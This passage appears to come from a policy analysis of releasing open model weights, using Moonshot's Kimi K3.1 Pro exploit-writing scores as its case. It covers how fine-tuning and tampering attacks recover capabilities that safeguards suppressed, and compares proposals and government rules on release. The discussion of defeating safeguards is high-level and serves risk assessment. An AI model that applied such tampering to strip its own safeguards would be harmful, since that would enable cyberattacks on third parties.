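Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The principle is clear, and few developers have stated one at all. But its baseline is closed models, so it would allow a release that gave attackers far more capability than any model they could previously download.

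The comparison with DeepSeek's model is more relevant, and it favours Moonshot. K3.1 Pro scores 81.0%, which doesn't raise the highest score among open models on this test. If fine-tuning restored its score to 90.5%, it would lead DeepSeek's model by 4.8 points, although the same fine-tuning might also improve DeepSeek's model. The test covers only single exploits, so it doesn't show how much the release helps with attacks that take many steps. On this evidence, the marginal risk may well be small for writing exploits, and is unknown for complete attacks.

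### Positions on release

Casper and colleagues expect a good future to include both open and closed models, and they don't propose a threshold above which developers should keep weights private. In their view, some models could enable serious misuse if released openly, while keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power. They mainly call for better safeguards and more openness about how developers test them. Of the ten most widely used open language models released in 2025, six came with at least a sentence on filtering or choosing data for safety, but none came with any mention of tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

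Özcan and colleagues go further and put the burden of proof on the developer. They want openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open, those above an agreed danger threshold would go only to verified researchers, and models that cannot be released safely would not be released at all. Their examples of restricted access come from medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give data only to approved users. The weakness of the proposal is in what would count as demonstrating safety. They describe TAR and unlearning as promising, though early, ways to make release safe, but later attacks recovered much of what these methods suppressed. Under their scheme, a developer should have to show that a model has low dangerous capability after strong tampering, not just that it applied a safeguard.

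A verified researcher who downloads the weights can leak them, and a single leak makes the model as available as one released openly. For the most dangerous models, it is safer to give researchers access through the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues discuss some technical arrangements between these two options. The developer could keep part of the model on its servers, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and every answer takes longer. The developer could also encrypt the model so that it runs only with the developer's cooperation, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than even a small language model has.

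Thinking Machines takes a similar position to Özcan and colleagues, but emphasises that decisions can change. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It could release a model later if the world had become better prepared. This fits revival well, because releasing too early, unlike waiting too long, can't be reversed.

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro was acceptable under Moonshot's own principle, but Özcan and colleagues' approach would probably have required evidence about the model after tampering, and restricted access if that evidence was bad. Moonshot first offered the model through its own service, which gave outsiders some time to test it. But it announced from the start that the weights would follow by 4 November, less than two weeks later. Releasing a model in stages is useful only if the developer is willing to postpone the next stage when it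 learns something worrying.

### What governments ask for

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when developers may release an advanced model's weights. The EU had just published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of both open and closed models should adopt core safety measures before release. Because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code places more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on them.

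In the United States, President Trump had rescinded the reporting requirements that President Biden introduced in 2023, which left a voluntary framework for managing risk. A further executive order in June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for measuring the models' hacking ability. Reviewers would notice an 81% score on a test of exploits, but to find an ability that training has suppressed, they would also have to fine-tune the model or ask the developer to do it.

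China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as mainly about content, intellectual property and users' rights. In October 2026, the government proposed export controls that come closer to addressing the problem. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws. The effect on a general coding model that can write exploits and that anyone abroad can download depends on the final wording.

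Any of these governments could require developers to report a model's dangerous capability after a standard set of tampering attacks run on a stated budget. This requirement would be fairly modest, since attacking most models costs far less than training them. It would also make developers' claims comparable, so a company could no longer appear safer just by attacking its own model less. But as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous to release. Attackers can download a model from any country, so a strict rule in one country protects its citizens only to the extent that developers elsewhere follow a similar rule.
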